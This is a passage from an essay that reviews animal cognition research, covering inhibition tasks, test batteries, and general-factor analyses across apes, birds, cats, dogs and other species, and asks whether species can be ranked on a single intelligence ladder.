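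Learning during the test also makes scores harder to interpret. Only three of the eleven great tits with cylinder experience passed on their first attempt, and the rest learned to pass within another trial or two. An average of 80 per cent over ten trials therefore mostly reflects birds that bump into the tube once or twice and then stop, rather than birds that usually resist temptation from the start.

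Parrots are an even harder case. They do well on many tests of reasoning and of waiting for a better reward, and the larger species have brains at least as big as those of crows. In *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017) tested 38 parrots and expected high scores. African grey parrots passed 34 per cent of trials, blue-headed macaws 33 per cent, blue-throated macaws 51 per cent and great green macaws 59 per cent.

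Unlike many of the great tits, these parrots had plenty of experience with transparent panels. But they sometimes touched the tube well away from the food, as if they were exploring the surface or were bored. When the researchers counted only touches aimed at the food as failures, the great green macaws' score rose to 77 per cent and the blue-throated macaws' to 67 per cent. The scores of the other two species hardly changed, though all of those birds were only about a year old and may not have finished developing.

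The great green macaws were also nearly perfect from about the sixth trial onwards. With 50 trials instead of ten, their average might have been close to a raven's. Kabadayi and colleagues warn that comparing averages may measure how fast species learn rather than how well they control their impulses. Learning speed is worth measuring too, but that would be a separate ranking.

### The same cats in four cylinders

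A study of eight pet cats from two households shows the problem most clearly. Cats stalk prey and walk along narrow ledges, so they should be good at holding back premature movements. Bobrowicz and Osvath (2018), in *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, gave each cat ten trials with each of four transparent cylinders, two large and two small, in glass and in plastic. The large ones were 18.5 centimetres across, wide enough for a cat's head. The small ones were 9.5 centimetres across, so the cat had to fish the food out with a paw.

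| Cylinder | Cats' score | A species that scored higher | A species that scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large glass | 98.75% | Orangutan (99.1%) | Bonobo (95.0%) |
| Large plastic | 97.5% | Orangutan (99.1%) | Bonobo (95.0%) |
| Small glass | 83.75% | New Caledonian crow (92.0%) | Rhesus macaque (80.0%) |
| Small plastic | 73.75% | Domestic dog (79.1%) | Great green macaw (59%) |

The same cats failed one of 80 trials with the large glass cylinder, placing them above bonobos and gorillas, but failed 21 of 80 with the small plastic one, placing them below dogs, wolves and scrub-jays. Presumably they were no less intelligent during the second test.

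Practice doesn't explain the difference, because the cats had the large glass cylinder first and their scores didn't improve over the trials with any of the cylinders. The cylinder's size had a significant effect on their scores. The difference between glass and plastic wasn't significant, but even that was enough to move the cats from just above macaques to below dogs.

Bobrowicz and Osvath ran two more experiments to find out which aspect of size mattered. The width of the opening mattered. With box-shaped tubes, the cats passed 97 to 99 per cent of trials when the openings were wide and 84 to 87 per cent when they were narrow. The length of the barrier made no significant difference. The cats found it much harder to resist food that touched the back of a transparent barrier than food a few centimetres behind it, perhaps partly because cats don't see well at very close range.

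To choose a score to represent cats, researchers could give every species the same cylinder, but a tube wide enough for a cat's whole head may have room only for an ape's hand, so the task would not be the same. They could instead adjust the cylinder for each species, as the parrot researchers did, but then the ranking depends on how well they judged the adjustment. Bastos and Taylor think both approaches are equally problematic. They mention a tube puzzle in which apes did far better once they could use a tool to pull the food towards them instead of pushing it away.

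Ranking species by their best scores is fair only if every species gets the same number of chances. The argument for using best scores is that a good performance is harder to explain away than a bad one. But the cats were tested with four cylinders, while most of the animals they outranked were tested with one. Bonobos might also have reached 98.75 per cent if they had been tested with four.

### What the test measures

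Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, argues that the cylinder task does not measure self-control. If he is right, even a version that suited every animal's body would not rank species by self-control. He defines self-control as getting the more valuable of two outcomes by putting up with a longer delay or more effort, as when a child leaves one marshmallow alone to get two later. In the cylinder task there is only one piece of food, and reaching straight for it gains nothing. Beran would call holding back from that reach behavioural inhibition, and Kabadayi and colleagues call it motor self-regulation.

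This would be a disagreement only about words if animals that did well on one kind of task also did well on the other. To test whether they do, Dunbar and Shultz (2025) reanalysed older data in *Self-control has a social role in primates*. They compared seven primate species' scores on five tasks that researchers had described as tests of inhibition, using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tasks on which the same species tend to do well.

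The tasks split into two groups. One contained the A-not-B task and a test of how long an animal will wait for a larger reward. The other contained three puzzles about space and obstacles. In one of these, food sits on a shelf behind one of two swing doors, and pushing that door knocks the food off, so the animal has to use the other door. Dunbar and Shultz think puzzles like this have more to do with understanding physical causes than with restraint. They group the cylinder task, which was not among the five, with the puzzles because it also requires a detour.

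Seven species is a very small sample for sorting five tasks into groups, and adding a few more could change the grouping. Dunbar and Shultz also compared several sets of inhibition scores directly and found that only one of ten correlations was statistically significant. But those comparisons used only four to seven species, so they would have missed all but the strongest relationships. Still, Bastos and Taylor cite a study within a single species, dogs, in which scores on different tests of inhibition also did not agree.

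### Where monkeys and apes keep an advantage

Dunbar and Shultz then reanalyzed the 2014 data to see which groups of animals did well on each task. In the A-not-B task, an animal that picks one of the three cups at random will be right a third of the time. Only monkeys and apes scored reliably higher than that, while lemurs and their relatives, rodents and birds did not. On the cylinder task, the groups did not differ significantly, and carnivores did at least as well as monkeys and apes.

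One of the two tasks therefore gives the ladder some support, and the other gives very little. Even the more favorable task only separates monkeys and apes from all other animals. That division would not put cats above mice, and it would separate lemurs from the other primates.

Dunbar and Shultz have a second reason to believe in the break. Richard Passingham and Steven Wise had proposed that this kind of restraint depends on the frontal pole, a region at the front of the brain that only monkeys and apes have. Marmosets and tamarins, which are small monkeys, lack this region. In another collection of test results, they tended to score like lemurs rather than like larger monkeys, as the proposal predicts.

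The behavioural evidence is weaker than it looks. Kabadayi and colleagues point out that each animal in the 2014 study had only one A-not-B trial, compared with ten cylinder trials, and that only four of the seven bird species took the A-not-B test. With so few species in a group, failing to beat chance may just mean there were not enough data. Also, an animal that chooses the middle cup, which never held food, has made a mistake but has not fallen back on an old habit, so its mistake is not a failure of inhibition.

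The most awkward result for Dunbar and Shultz comes from New Caledonian crows. Crows with no special preparation did badly on the A-not-B task, but crows that had first learned to track a human hand as it moved among several cups and put food in one of them did about as well as great apes. The task requires an animal to follow a human hand's movements, and captive apes may have had far more practice at that than most birds.

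Monkeys and apes seem to have an advantage in the A-not-B task as researchers usually run it. But at least one bird can match them after some training with hands, so the advantage probably doesn't come from restraint alone. Repeating the hand training with squirrels, lemurs and dogs would be a good way to test how much of the gap remains.

### What a single test can rank

A test like the cylinder can accurately rank species by how well they do with a particular apparatus after a particular amount of experience. For example, the cats beat the published score for bonobos in one tube and fell short of the published score for dogs in another.

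High scores can also settle some arguments that low scores can't. Ravens and great tits show that an animal doesn't need a large brain to do well on the cylinder task, and contextual variables don't change that. The parrots' low scores don't show that parrots are impulsive, because context could explain them.

Researchers can treat a low score as a lack of ability only if the gap remains after they try the changes most likely to help, such as a wider opening, more practice or a task that uses a different sense. They also have to try about as hard for every species. This is easiest for close relatives with similar bodies, because fewer things need adjusting. It is harder for animals that differ more, and a ladder from mouse to human requires comparing very different animals.

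Even if someone did all of this and produced fair rankings for both the cylinder and A-not-B tasks, present evidence suggests the rankings would differ on carnivores, which do as well as monkeys and apes on one task but have no proven success on the other. Neither test shows which ranking should count for more.

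## Do apes, crows, parrots and octopuses excel at different things?

The cylinder task gives each species a single score. A test battery, a fixed set of tests that every individual or species takes, gives each species a capability profile. If minds nest, a higher species should match or beat a lower one on every test.

The best-known example is the Primate Cognition Test Battery, which Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) used in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* to compare two explanations of what is special about human minds. One is that humans have more general intelligence, such as better memory and faster learning. If so, young children should outperform apes by about the same margin on every kind of problem. The other, the cultural intelligence hypothesis, is that humans have an early-developing talent for learning from and communicating with other people,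 and acquire most of their other unusual abilities by growing up in a culture. In that case, very young children should outperform apes on social problems but not on physical ones.

### Toddlers and chimpanzees

Herrmann and colleagues tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year but were too young for school. In many of the 16 tasks, an experimenter hides a reward in one of two or three places and the child or ape chooses one. These are the percentages of correct trials:

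| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans | Significant lead, children v. chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical** | | | | |
| Remember where rewards are | 91 | 95 | 85 | None |
| Track a reward moved out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 | Children |
| Track a reward on a rotating tray | 55 | 56 | 46 | None |
| Track a reward as cups swap places | 57 | 70 | 47 | Chimpanzees |
| Choose the larger amount | 71 | 66 | 64 | None |
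| Choose the larger amount after an addition | 64 | 69 | 61 | Chimpanzees |
| Find a reward from its rattle | 85 | 61 | 56 | Children |
| Find a reward from the bump it makes | 83 | 68 | 64 | Children |
| Rake in a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 | Chimpanzees |
| Tell a working tool from a useless one | 71 | 61 | 63 | Children |
| **Social** | | | | |
| Copy a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 | Children |
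| Use a person's hint about a hidden reward | 84 | 63 | 65 | Children |
| Show a person where a reward is | 72 | 74 | 73 | None |
| Gesture in a way that suits where a person is looking | 59 | 34 | 26 | Children |
| Follow a person's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 | Children |
| Work out what a person is trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 | Children |

Guessing gives 50 per cent on some tasks and 33 per cent on others, so scores in different rows can't be compared.

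On average, children and chimpanzees both scored 68 per cent on the physical tasks, and orangutans scored 59 per cent. On the social tasks, children scored 74 per cent, chimpanzees 36 and orangutans 33. Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis.

Although children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks overall, children were better at four of the ten tasks and chimpanzees at three. Raking with a stick was a single trial, but it makes up a quarter of the score for understanding causes. On the other three causal tasks, the children averaged 80 per cent and the chimpanzees 63. Without the raking trial, the children would have scored higher on causes, and slightly higher on the physical tasks as a whole. Herrmann and colleagues notice the children's lead on these tasks and allow that the human speciality might be understanding hidden causes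 in general, with other people's goals as a special case.

The size of the social gap also depends on how the social score is weighted. Copying a demonstrated solution counts for a third of that score, and without it, the children's lead shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still large.

A more serious worry is that humans designed and ran the tests, so the children, unlike the apes, were tested by their own species. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that this matters. But Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, cite evidence that chimpanzees get better at finding hidden food when the experimenter competes with them for it instead of helping. Some of the apes' low social scores may therefore reflect chimpanzees' difficulty making sense of a helpful stranger.

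According to Herrmann and colleagues, dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. Without agreement on how much each kind of task should count, neither species ranks above the other. A defender of the ladder could call the dogs' social advantage a contextual variable, since people have bred dogs to live with them.

Other pairs have a clear order, at least on these tests. The orangutans did not significantly beat the chimpanzees at anything. *Where's the cookie?* compares monkeys, apes and dogs on five versions of the task in which cups swap places. The apes' average scores ranged from 3.63 to 4.00, the monkeys' from 2.84 to 3.74 and the dogs' from 1.00 to 2.85. Monkeys beat dogs on all five versions, and apes beat monkeys on four.

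However, apes and monkeys may differ little in cognitive ability. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the battery to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised that the monkeys' results were largely comparable to those of apes. Chimpanzees outscored the macaques only on spatial tasks and tool use.

### Eight ravens

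In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted the battery so that birds could answer with their beaks. Their version has 15 tasks and leaves out raking with a stick. They tested eight hand-raised ravens at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months old, though one stopped cooperating during the second round.

The ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on tests of quantities and of understanding others. They scored slightly lower on causes and communication, and clearly lower on space. Their scores hardly changed between four and sixteen months of age.

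The ravens' weakness on spatial tasks is odd, because ravens hide food in many places and have to find it again. Birds that store food are a standard example of a specialised ability. Pika and colleagues note that these birds have a larger hippocampus, a brain region involved in remembering places, relative to the rest of the forebrain than birds that store little or none. If a raven remembered its stores better than an ape could, that would count against a ladder that put apes above ravens. But the battery doesn't test this. The bird mostly has to follow food that a person is moving around, whereas a raven looking for its own store only has to remember where it put it.

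Pika and colleagues suspect that the ravens saw the experimenter as a rival for the food. Ravens are highly competitive, and these ones may have paid more attention to the person than to the cups. There is other evidence that human testers put ravens at a disadvantage. In an earlier study, young ravens began to follow the gaze of other ravens at about eight weeks old, but took another seven weeks to follow a human's.

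However, the two people who tested the ravens had also raised them, which probably helped the birds. The ravens also had four rounds of testing, but if practice had helped much, their scores would presumably have risen from one round to the next.

Eight ravens are too few to show that ravens and apes are equal, because such a small sample can easily miss a real difference. The estimates for several of the scales are also very uncertain. Even the claim that the gap between ravens and apes varies by type of task rests on a p-value of 0.059, which Pika and colleagues call significant although it just misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence about spatial tasks is somewhat stronger. The apes' advantage over the ravens was larger on spatial tasks than on causal ones, and the confidence intervals for both ape species exclude zero.

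Pika and colleagues don't claim that these eight birds represent all ravens. They also don't claim that ravens and apes have generally similar minds, since two species can get the same score through different mental processes.

The ravens did not significantly beat the apes on any part of the battery. Their results count against ranking birds far below apes, but they are compatible with a ladder with ravens just below chimpanzees.

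### Parrots at chance

Parrots did much worse. Krasheninnikova, Berardi and colleagues (2019), in *Primate cognition test battery in parrots*, gave the battery to the same four species that had scored low on the cylinder task. They tested 37 birds, according to the review *Recent developments in parrot cognition*. As groups, the birds performed at chance throughout, though a few individuals did well on single tasks. The four species did not differ in performance.

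Chimpanzees outperformed the parrots on physical tasks but not on social ones. The social result is weak evidence that parrots understand people, because parrots could do about as well as the chimpanzees by guessing. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and Herrmann's chimpanzees got only 63 per cent when a person hinted at the right cup and 59 per cent when they had to work out what a person was trying to do.

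Other tests give a very different picture of parrots. *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot* (2018) describes a grey parrot called Griffin who solved a problem with two pairs of cups and one reward hidden in each pair. If the experimenter shows that one cup is empty, the other cup in that pair must contain a reward, while each cup in the other pair has only an even chance. Griffin chose the certain cup more reliably than great apes or preschool children do on such tasks, and control tests ruled out the simpler explanation that he was choosing whatever was next to an empty cup. His success shows that a grey parrot can solve this problem, but results from one bird can't show what is typical of the species.

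*Parrots get probability, use stats to make choices* (2020) describes six kea, large parrots from New Zealand, that learned that black tokens brought food and orange ones did not. The kea then made choices based on the probability of getting a black token. Researchers had previously seen this ability only in great apes.

The battery may have suited ravens better than parrots because of who ran it. Ten familiar experimenters and four unfamiliar assistants tested the parrots, and none of the ten had raised them. Krasheninnikova and colleagues are unsure whether the parrots' chance-level scores reflect their abilities or the constraints of the tasks. Given the evidence from Griffin and the kea, the constraints seem the more likely explanation for at least some of the battery. If so, the battery's profile of parrots is nearly useless for ranking them.

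### A chimpanzee's memory for numerals

The most famous case of an animal beating humans at a mental task is that of Ayumu, a young chimpanzee in Kyoto. Inoue and Matsuzawa reported the result in 2007 in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*. They had taught six chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the memory test, five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared in random positions for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them. The chimpanzee then had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals, which random guessing would achieve once in 120 trials on average.

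The chimpanzee Ayumu still got about 79 per cent of trials right when the numerals stayed visible for only 210 milliseconds, too short a time to look around the screen. None of the nine university students scored nearly as high. The students got worse as the display time got shorter, while Ayumu's score stayed about the same. At the longest display time, 650 milliseconds, Ayumu's lead over the students was not significant.

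Ayumu had far more practice than the students, who each took a single session of 50 trials. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) let two people practise, and both became as accurate as Ayumu. This shows that humans can match him, but two people are too few to show how quickly most would learn to do so. Inoue and Matsuzawa had also chosen the best young chimpanzee for the comparison. Ayumu's mother, Ai, scored below the students' average.

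Some researchers think that chimpanzees' working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, is much worse than ours. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) puts its capacity at about two items, give or take one, against about seven for an adult human, and compares chimpanzees to children of four or five. But the figure of two originally came from observing how chimpanzees crack nuts, and some psychologists put the human figure at only four.

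Ayumu's five numerals are hard to reconcile with a limit of two or three items. Ayumu may have retained the display as a picture, roughly as Inoue and Matsuzawa suggest, and that may differ from holding separate pieces of information in mind. Völter, Mundry and colleagues (2019), in *Chimpanzees flexibly update working memory contents and show susceptibility to distraction*, used a different test, in which the animal has to remember where it has already searched. *Chimpanzees' working memory similar to ours*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, reports the similarity in its title but adds that the chimpanzees, unlike humans, did not use search strategies to make the task easier. So even "working memory" may cover several abilities on which the two species compare differently.

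In a later study of the same chimpanzees, humans had the advantage of practice. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (Muramatsu and Matsuzawa, 2023) describes more than three and a half years of teaching the chimpanzees to put numerals up to 19 in order. Ai and Ayumu came to the test booth on 630 days. One chimpanzee, Pal, learned to order the two-digit numerals perfectly. Six human adults took the version without a memory component and found it easy with no training, because they had used numerals since childhood.

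### Pigeons and the Monty Hall problem

Pigeons appear to have beaten students at the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle notorious for fooling people. A prize is behind one of three doors. You choose a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens a different door that has no prize. You can then stay with your first choice or switch to the remaining door. *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* explains that your first choice is right one time in three, so switching wins the other two times.

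Neatorama's *Pigeons Outperform Humans at Monty Hall Dilemma* (2010) describes a version of the Monty Hall problem that Walter Herbranson and Julia Schroeder built for pigeons in 2010. A pigeon pecked one of three lit keys. All three went dark, and a second later two lit up again, including the one it had chosen. If the pigeon then pecked the right key, it got grain. On the first day, the six pigeons switched to the other key on about a third of trials. After a month, they all switched almost every time.

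Students who played many times switched on only about two thirds of trials, according to National Geographic's *Pigeons outperform humans at the Monty Hall Dilemma*. Someone who switches on a random two thirds of trials wins about 56 per cent of the time, compared with about 67 per cent for someone who always switches. If the students were matching at random, as Bitterman's goldfish did, he would have classified them as "fish-like" and the pigeons as "rat-like".

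The experiment shows less than its title suggests, though. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Pigeons outperform humans at the Monty Hall dilemma* points out that a pigeon with a month of feedback is not solving the classic puzzle, where people have to reason out the answer in advance, and that each condition had only six people.

The result has also proved fragile. Other experimenters gave a similar task to pigeons, preschoolers and college students, and the students took much less time than the pigeons to start switching on most trials. Most individuals in each group did not switch every time. When the experimenters gave switching a 90 per cent chance of winning, all the students and all but one of the pigeons learned to switch nearly always. The main difficulty may be noticing the difference between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of a reward. Ranking either pigeons or students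 above the other on this task would be rash.

### Spiders and octopuses

*Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders, has a brain that would fit on a pinhead. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a *Portia* on top of a tower could see two boxes, one with lures made from dead spiders and the other with pieces of leaf. A separate walkway led to each box. To reach the lures without crossing water, which it avoids, the spider had to climb down and walk away from them to the start of the correct walkway. The experimenters removed the lures and the leaves once the spider had left the top of the tower, so it couldn't check where the prey was.

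Of the spiders that chose a walkway, 251 took the correct one and 15 took the wrong one. This is a success rate of 94 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Each spider had one trial and had never seen the apparatus before, so none could have learned the route by trial and error.

Cross and colleagues fit this into a ladder borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Darwinian creatures have fixed responses, Skinnerian creatures learn by trial and error, Popperian creatures plan before they act, and Gregorian creatures also think with tools such as language. They argue that *Portia* is Popperian, one level below humans, and think its ability to plan is innate. If so, an animal might be able to plan without first being good at trial-and-error learning, which would count against the sequence claim. But the experiments don't show that *Portia* learns badly, so the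 spider is not yet a counterexample.

Octopuses have a much greater reputation for intelligence than spiders, but little of the evidence lets us compare them with apes or crows. Cross and colleagues mention detour experiments in which octopuses, turtles, dogs and cats see a target, such as food, behind a transparent barrier. Typically the animal tries repeatedly to reach the target directly before eventually going round. The spider *Portia* did not behave like this, but its task had no barrier to bump into and had an obvious walkway to look for, so the two results can't show that a spider plans better than an octopus.

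Octopuses also lack a profile like those of chimpanzees and ravens. Many of the battery's tasks would be hard to adapt for them, since they depend on watching a person's hands or eyes. Evidence on their relatives is even scarcer, because most cognitive studies of cephalopods, the group that also includes cuttlefish and squid, use octopuses. Nobody has given apes, crows and octopuses enough of the same tests to show whether octopuses excel at anything the other two don't.

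### Different brains, similar scores

The lines leading to birds and mammals separated about 300 million years ago, according to Pika and colleagues, and bird brains lack the six-layered cortex of mammals. If ravens and apes have similar abilities, they may have evolved them separately, through convergent evolution, or inherited them from their common ancestor.

Comparing apes and crows with their relatives can help show whether they inherited an ability from a common ancestor or evolved it separately. Apes and crows can find food after it has been moved out of sight, while lemurs and ring doves fail similar tests. Either the common ancestor had this ability and lemurs and doves each lost it, or apes and crows each evolved it separately. Both histories need two changes, so neither is obviously simpler, but a larger number of failing species would favour separate origins.

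Convergence fits the idea of general intelligence fairly well. If distant lineages keep evolving a similar mixture of memory, planning and social skill, that mixture may be a real trait that species have to different degrees. But convergence does not show that the lineages went through the same stages, and species can get similar scores by different methods, as Ayumu and the students may have done on the memory task.

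### Whether humans come first at everything

No other animal in these cases clearly beats adult humans who have had comparable practice. Silberberg and Kearns closed the gap with Ayumu, and the pigeons' lead didn't last. The evidence that chimpanzees beat children is stronger, but the children were two and a half, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Most human adults could presumably use a stick to rake in a reward.

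Humans may well come first, or tie for first, on most tasks that don't depend on a special sense such as a bat's sonar. But that would be true of humans who grow up with language, schooling and other people's inventions. Herrmann and colleagues think that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities. In their tests, children and chimpanzees scored almost the same on quantities, 67 and 68 per cent. A few years later the children would be doing written arithmetic, largely because adults had taught them numerals.

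It is hard to tell how much of this is due to language, because the children in the study already talked. Their social skill could have come from language or helped them to learn it. The children were also better at finding a reward from its rattle or the bump it made. This counts slightly against Macphail's view that language might explain the whole human advantage, unless a year of talking also helps with such tasks.

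Culture doesn't improve performance on every test. National Geographic notes that 13- and 14-year-olds did better than university students at learning to switch in the Monty Hall problem. University students may look for a clever pattern where there isn't one.

### Reversals and rankings

The nesting claim fails if each of two species can do something the other can't. The strongest candidates among these results are dogs and chimpanzees, because dogs do better on social problems and chimpanzees do better on physical ones. Parrots and apes may be another such pair, if other parrots can do what Griffin did and parrots really are worse than apes at the physical tasks in the battery. But even these cases show only that one species does *better* than another, not that the other can't do the task at all. Chimpanzees, for example, still used a person's hint 63 per cent of the time.

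The best-known cases are weaker evidence that species excel at different things. The results from Ayumu, a chimpanzee, and from the pigeons may show only that practice matters. The ravens' scores are the most surprising, but they only matched the apes' scores or fell below them, as we would expect if ravens' abilities were a subset of apes' abilities.

Researchers can still rank the species by their total scores, but the order of dogs and chimpanzees could depend on how many social tasks the test includes. That choice would make little difference to the order of chimpanzees and orangutans, because the chimpanzees did about as well as the orangutans or better on every task.

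## Is there a general factor that ranks species after all?

The weights matter less if species that do well on one test also tend to do well on the others. People who score well on one cognitive test tend to score well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Psychologists summarise this tendency with a statistical quantity called the general factor, or *g*. If species showed the same tendency, researchers could rank them by *g*, and the claim that species can be ranked would no longer depend on any single test.

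### How the calculation works

Suppose many people take five tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Principal component analysis finds the weighted total of the five scores that captures as much of their variation as possible. In this example the weights are equal, because each test correlates equally with the others.

If each of the five tests has a variance of 1, their total variance is 5. The first component accounts for 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6 of this, where the 1 is a test's correlation with itself and each 0.4 is its correlation with one of the other four. That is 2.6 / 5 = 52 per cent of the total variance.

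That sounds like a lot, but five completely unrelated tests would still have a first component of 20 per cent. The share also falls as the number of tests grows:

| Number of tests | All correlations 0 | All correlations 0.2 | All correlations 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 36% | 52% |
| 11 | 9% | 27% | 45% |

A related method, factor analysis, counts only the variation that tests share. With five tests that all correlate at 0.4, it would assign 40 per cent of the variance to a general factor. Each test's correlation with that factor, called its loading, would be about 0.63, the square root of 0.4.

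Even with this fairly strong factor, the ranking of species depends partly on how researchers weight the tests. If one researcher counts only the first two tests and another counts only the last three, their totals will correlate at about 0.62. Assuming the scores follow a bell curve, they will rank about 71 per cent of pairs of species in the same order.

### Individuals and species

In *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017), a review of the animal evidence, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik ask separately whether individuals of the same species differ on a general factor and whether species do.

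A general factor can exist within each species without ranking one species above another. Suppose good health improves a dog's score on every test, and a chimpanzee's too. Each species would then have a general factor, but dogs could still beat chimpanzees on social tests and lose to them on physical ones.

Conversely, tests could correlate across species without correlating within any of them, if species have many separate abilities that happen to nest. That would give us a ladder without general intelligence. Burkart and colleagues think this is unlikely in primates, partly because the factor across primate species correlates with brain size.

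### Mice, monkeys and dogs

The best evidence for a general factor within a species comes from mice. The usual battery has five tasks, including telling odours apart, learning a route through a maze and learning to fear a signal. Burkart and colleagues report that the first factor in rodent studies generally accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation, though at least one mouse study found no general factor. With five tasks, 40 per cent corresponds to an average correlation of 0.25 between tasks.

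One team checked what the mouse factor might reflect by taking 21 further measurements of 43 mice, such as running speed, balance and reactions to stress. General activity, physical ability and fear did not explain the factor. Mice that explored more tended to score higher, but anti-anxiety drugs made mice explore more without improving their scores. The factor also predicted how well mice could work out the meaning of a new item by ruling out the familiar ones.

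The evidence from monkeys is weaker. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins. Every task loaded positively on a general factor, from 0.25 for grabbing a swinging raisin to 0.54 for the A-not-B task. The factor therefore accounted for only 6 to 29 per cent of the variance in each task (the square of its loading). A monkey that ranked above another on the factor also did better on a given task 64.5 per cent of the time, excluding ties. Random data reached that figure in only about 2 per cent of simulations, so the factor is probably real, but it only weakly predicts performance on any one task.

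Researchers who gave chimpanzees much the same tests disagree about whether chimpanzees have a general factor. Herrmann and colleagues reanalysed their data on chimpanzees and toddlers in 2010 and did not find one in either group. A later team gave 13 of the tasks to 99 chimpanzees and found one, and genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in it. Psychologists find a general factor in almost every large set of human test scores, so its absence in the toddlers suggests that the set of tasks or the 2010 analysis was bad at detecting one. Burkart and colleagues point out that the 2010 analysis required the researchers to decide in advance which tasks belonged together, and that human intelligence tests don't usually include social tasks.

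Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024), in *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, tested 129 dogs, a larger sample than in most studies, and retested many of them. They dropped a task in which dogs follow a pointing gesture, because the same dog's score varied too much between sessions. The remaining tasks formed two groups, problem solving and learning, which correlated at 0.47. A model with a general factor above the two groups fitted the retest data best. But with only two groups, such a factor adds little to the observation that they correlate.

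The dogs' general scores also predicted how quickly 59 of them learned a separate task, which is some evidence that the scores measure a general ability. But dogs that were more active and more interested in new objects also scored higher, so some of the factor may reflect temperament.

### Pigeons, pheasants and babblers

In *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons*, Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) gave 22 pigeons four touchscreen tasks. The birds had to learn which pictures went together, adjust to repeated reversals of which choice was rewarded, remember a colour for a few seconds, and peck a target as soon as it lit up. The memory task gave two measures, for a total of five.

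The pigeons' results look much more like two abilities than one, because the first component explained 36 per cent of the variance and the second explained almost as much, 32 per cent. If six tests measured two unrelated abilities, with three tests for each, and tests of the same ability correlated at 0.6, the first component would explain (1 + 2 × 0.6) / 6 = 37 per cent of the variance, and so would the second. If the six tests instead measured a single general ability and all correlated at 0.24, the first component would still explain (1 + 5 × 0.24) / 6 = 37 per cent, but the second would explain only 13 per cent.

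Flaim and Blaisdell's results are weak evidence for a general factor in pigeons. When they left out the reaction-time task, the share of variance explained by the first component rose to 44 or 45 per cent, and every remaining measure had a positive loading. They had reason to leave it out, since they couldn't separate the time a pigeon took to decide from the time it took to move. But the picture-matching task had loadings of only 0.16 to 0.25, and two of the other three measures came from the same memory task. The pigeons also ranged from 1 to 18 years old, and the older ones tended to do worse on the reaction-time and picture-matching tasks. Flaim and Blaisdell acknowledge that their sample was too small.

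In *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, Van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a bird that does well on a task also does well on a near copy of it. Their 31 pheasant chicks learned that green meant food and blue did not, and then learned the reverse. The chicks later did the same with yellow and pink. Scores on the two initial tasks correlated at −0.07, and scores on the two reversals at 0.13.

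When van Horik and colleagues analysed all nine tasks together, the first factor was no larger than one from randomly shuffled scores. They then tried all 84 ways of choosing six of the tasks, and 14 of them gave a statistically significant factor that accounted for 29 to 36 per cent of the variation. A researcher who had chosen one of those 14 sets could have reported a general factor of about the usual size.

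The pheasants aren't good evidence against a general factor either. A test that barely correlates with a copy of itself can't correlate strongly with anything else, so noise would have hidden any general ability the birds had. Also, only 31 of the 200 chicks completed every trial.

*General cognitive performance declines with female age* (2022), by Soravia, Ashton and colleagues, reported the most impressive figure, with one factor accounting for 59.5 per cent of the variation among 38 wild southern pied babblers. But the study used only three tasks, so the average correlation between tasks was probably about 0.39. Babblers with lower scores also raised more fledglings per year, so a higher score does not seem to have improved breeding success.

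### Great apes against other primates

The strongest case for ranking species comes from *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?* (2006), by Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson. They searched decades of published experiments for fair comparisons between non-human primates, which covered 24 genera (groups of closely related species, such as the macaques) and nine kinds of problem. In one kind, the animal may pull just one of several strings, which may cross, and only one is tied to food. In another, it must pick the odd one out of three objects.

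They combined studies only if the procedures were nearly identical and the animals had similar backgrounds. This left 30 procedures, and they ranked the genera within each. They then modelled each genus's performance as the sum of three things:

performance = general ability + advantage or disadvantage on that kind of problem + random error

None of the advantages or disadvantages that genera had on particular tasks was statistically significant, and the model worked just as well without the middle term, which represents them. That term would be large if primates were mostly specialists, with lemurs, for example, doing well with strings and badly with odd objects. General ability alone gave the right order in 194 of 229 comparisons between two genera, or 84.7 per cent.

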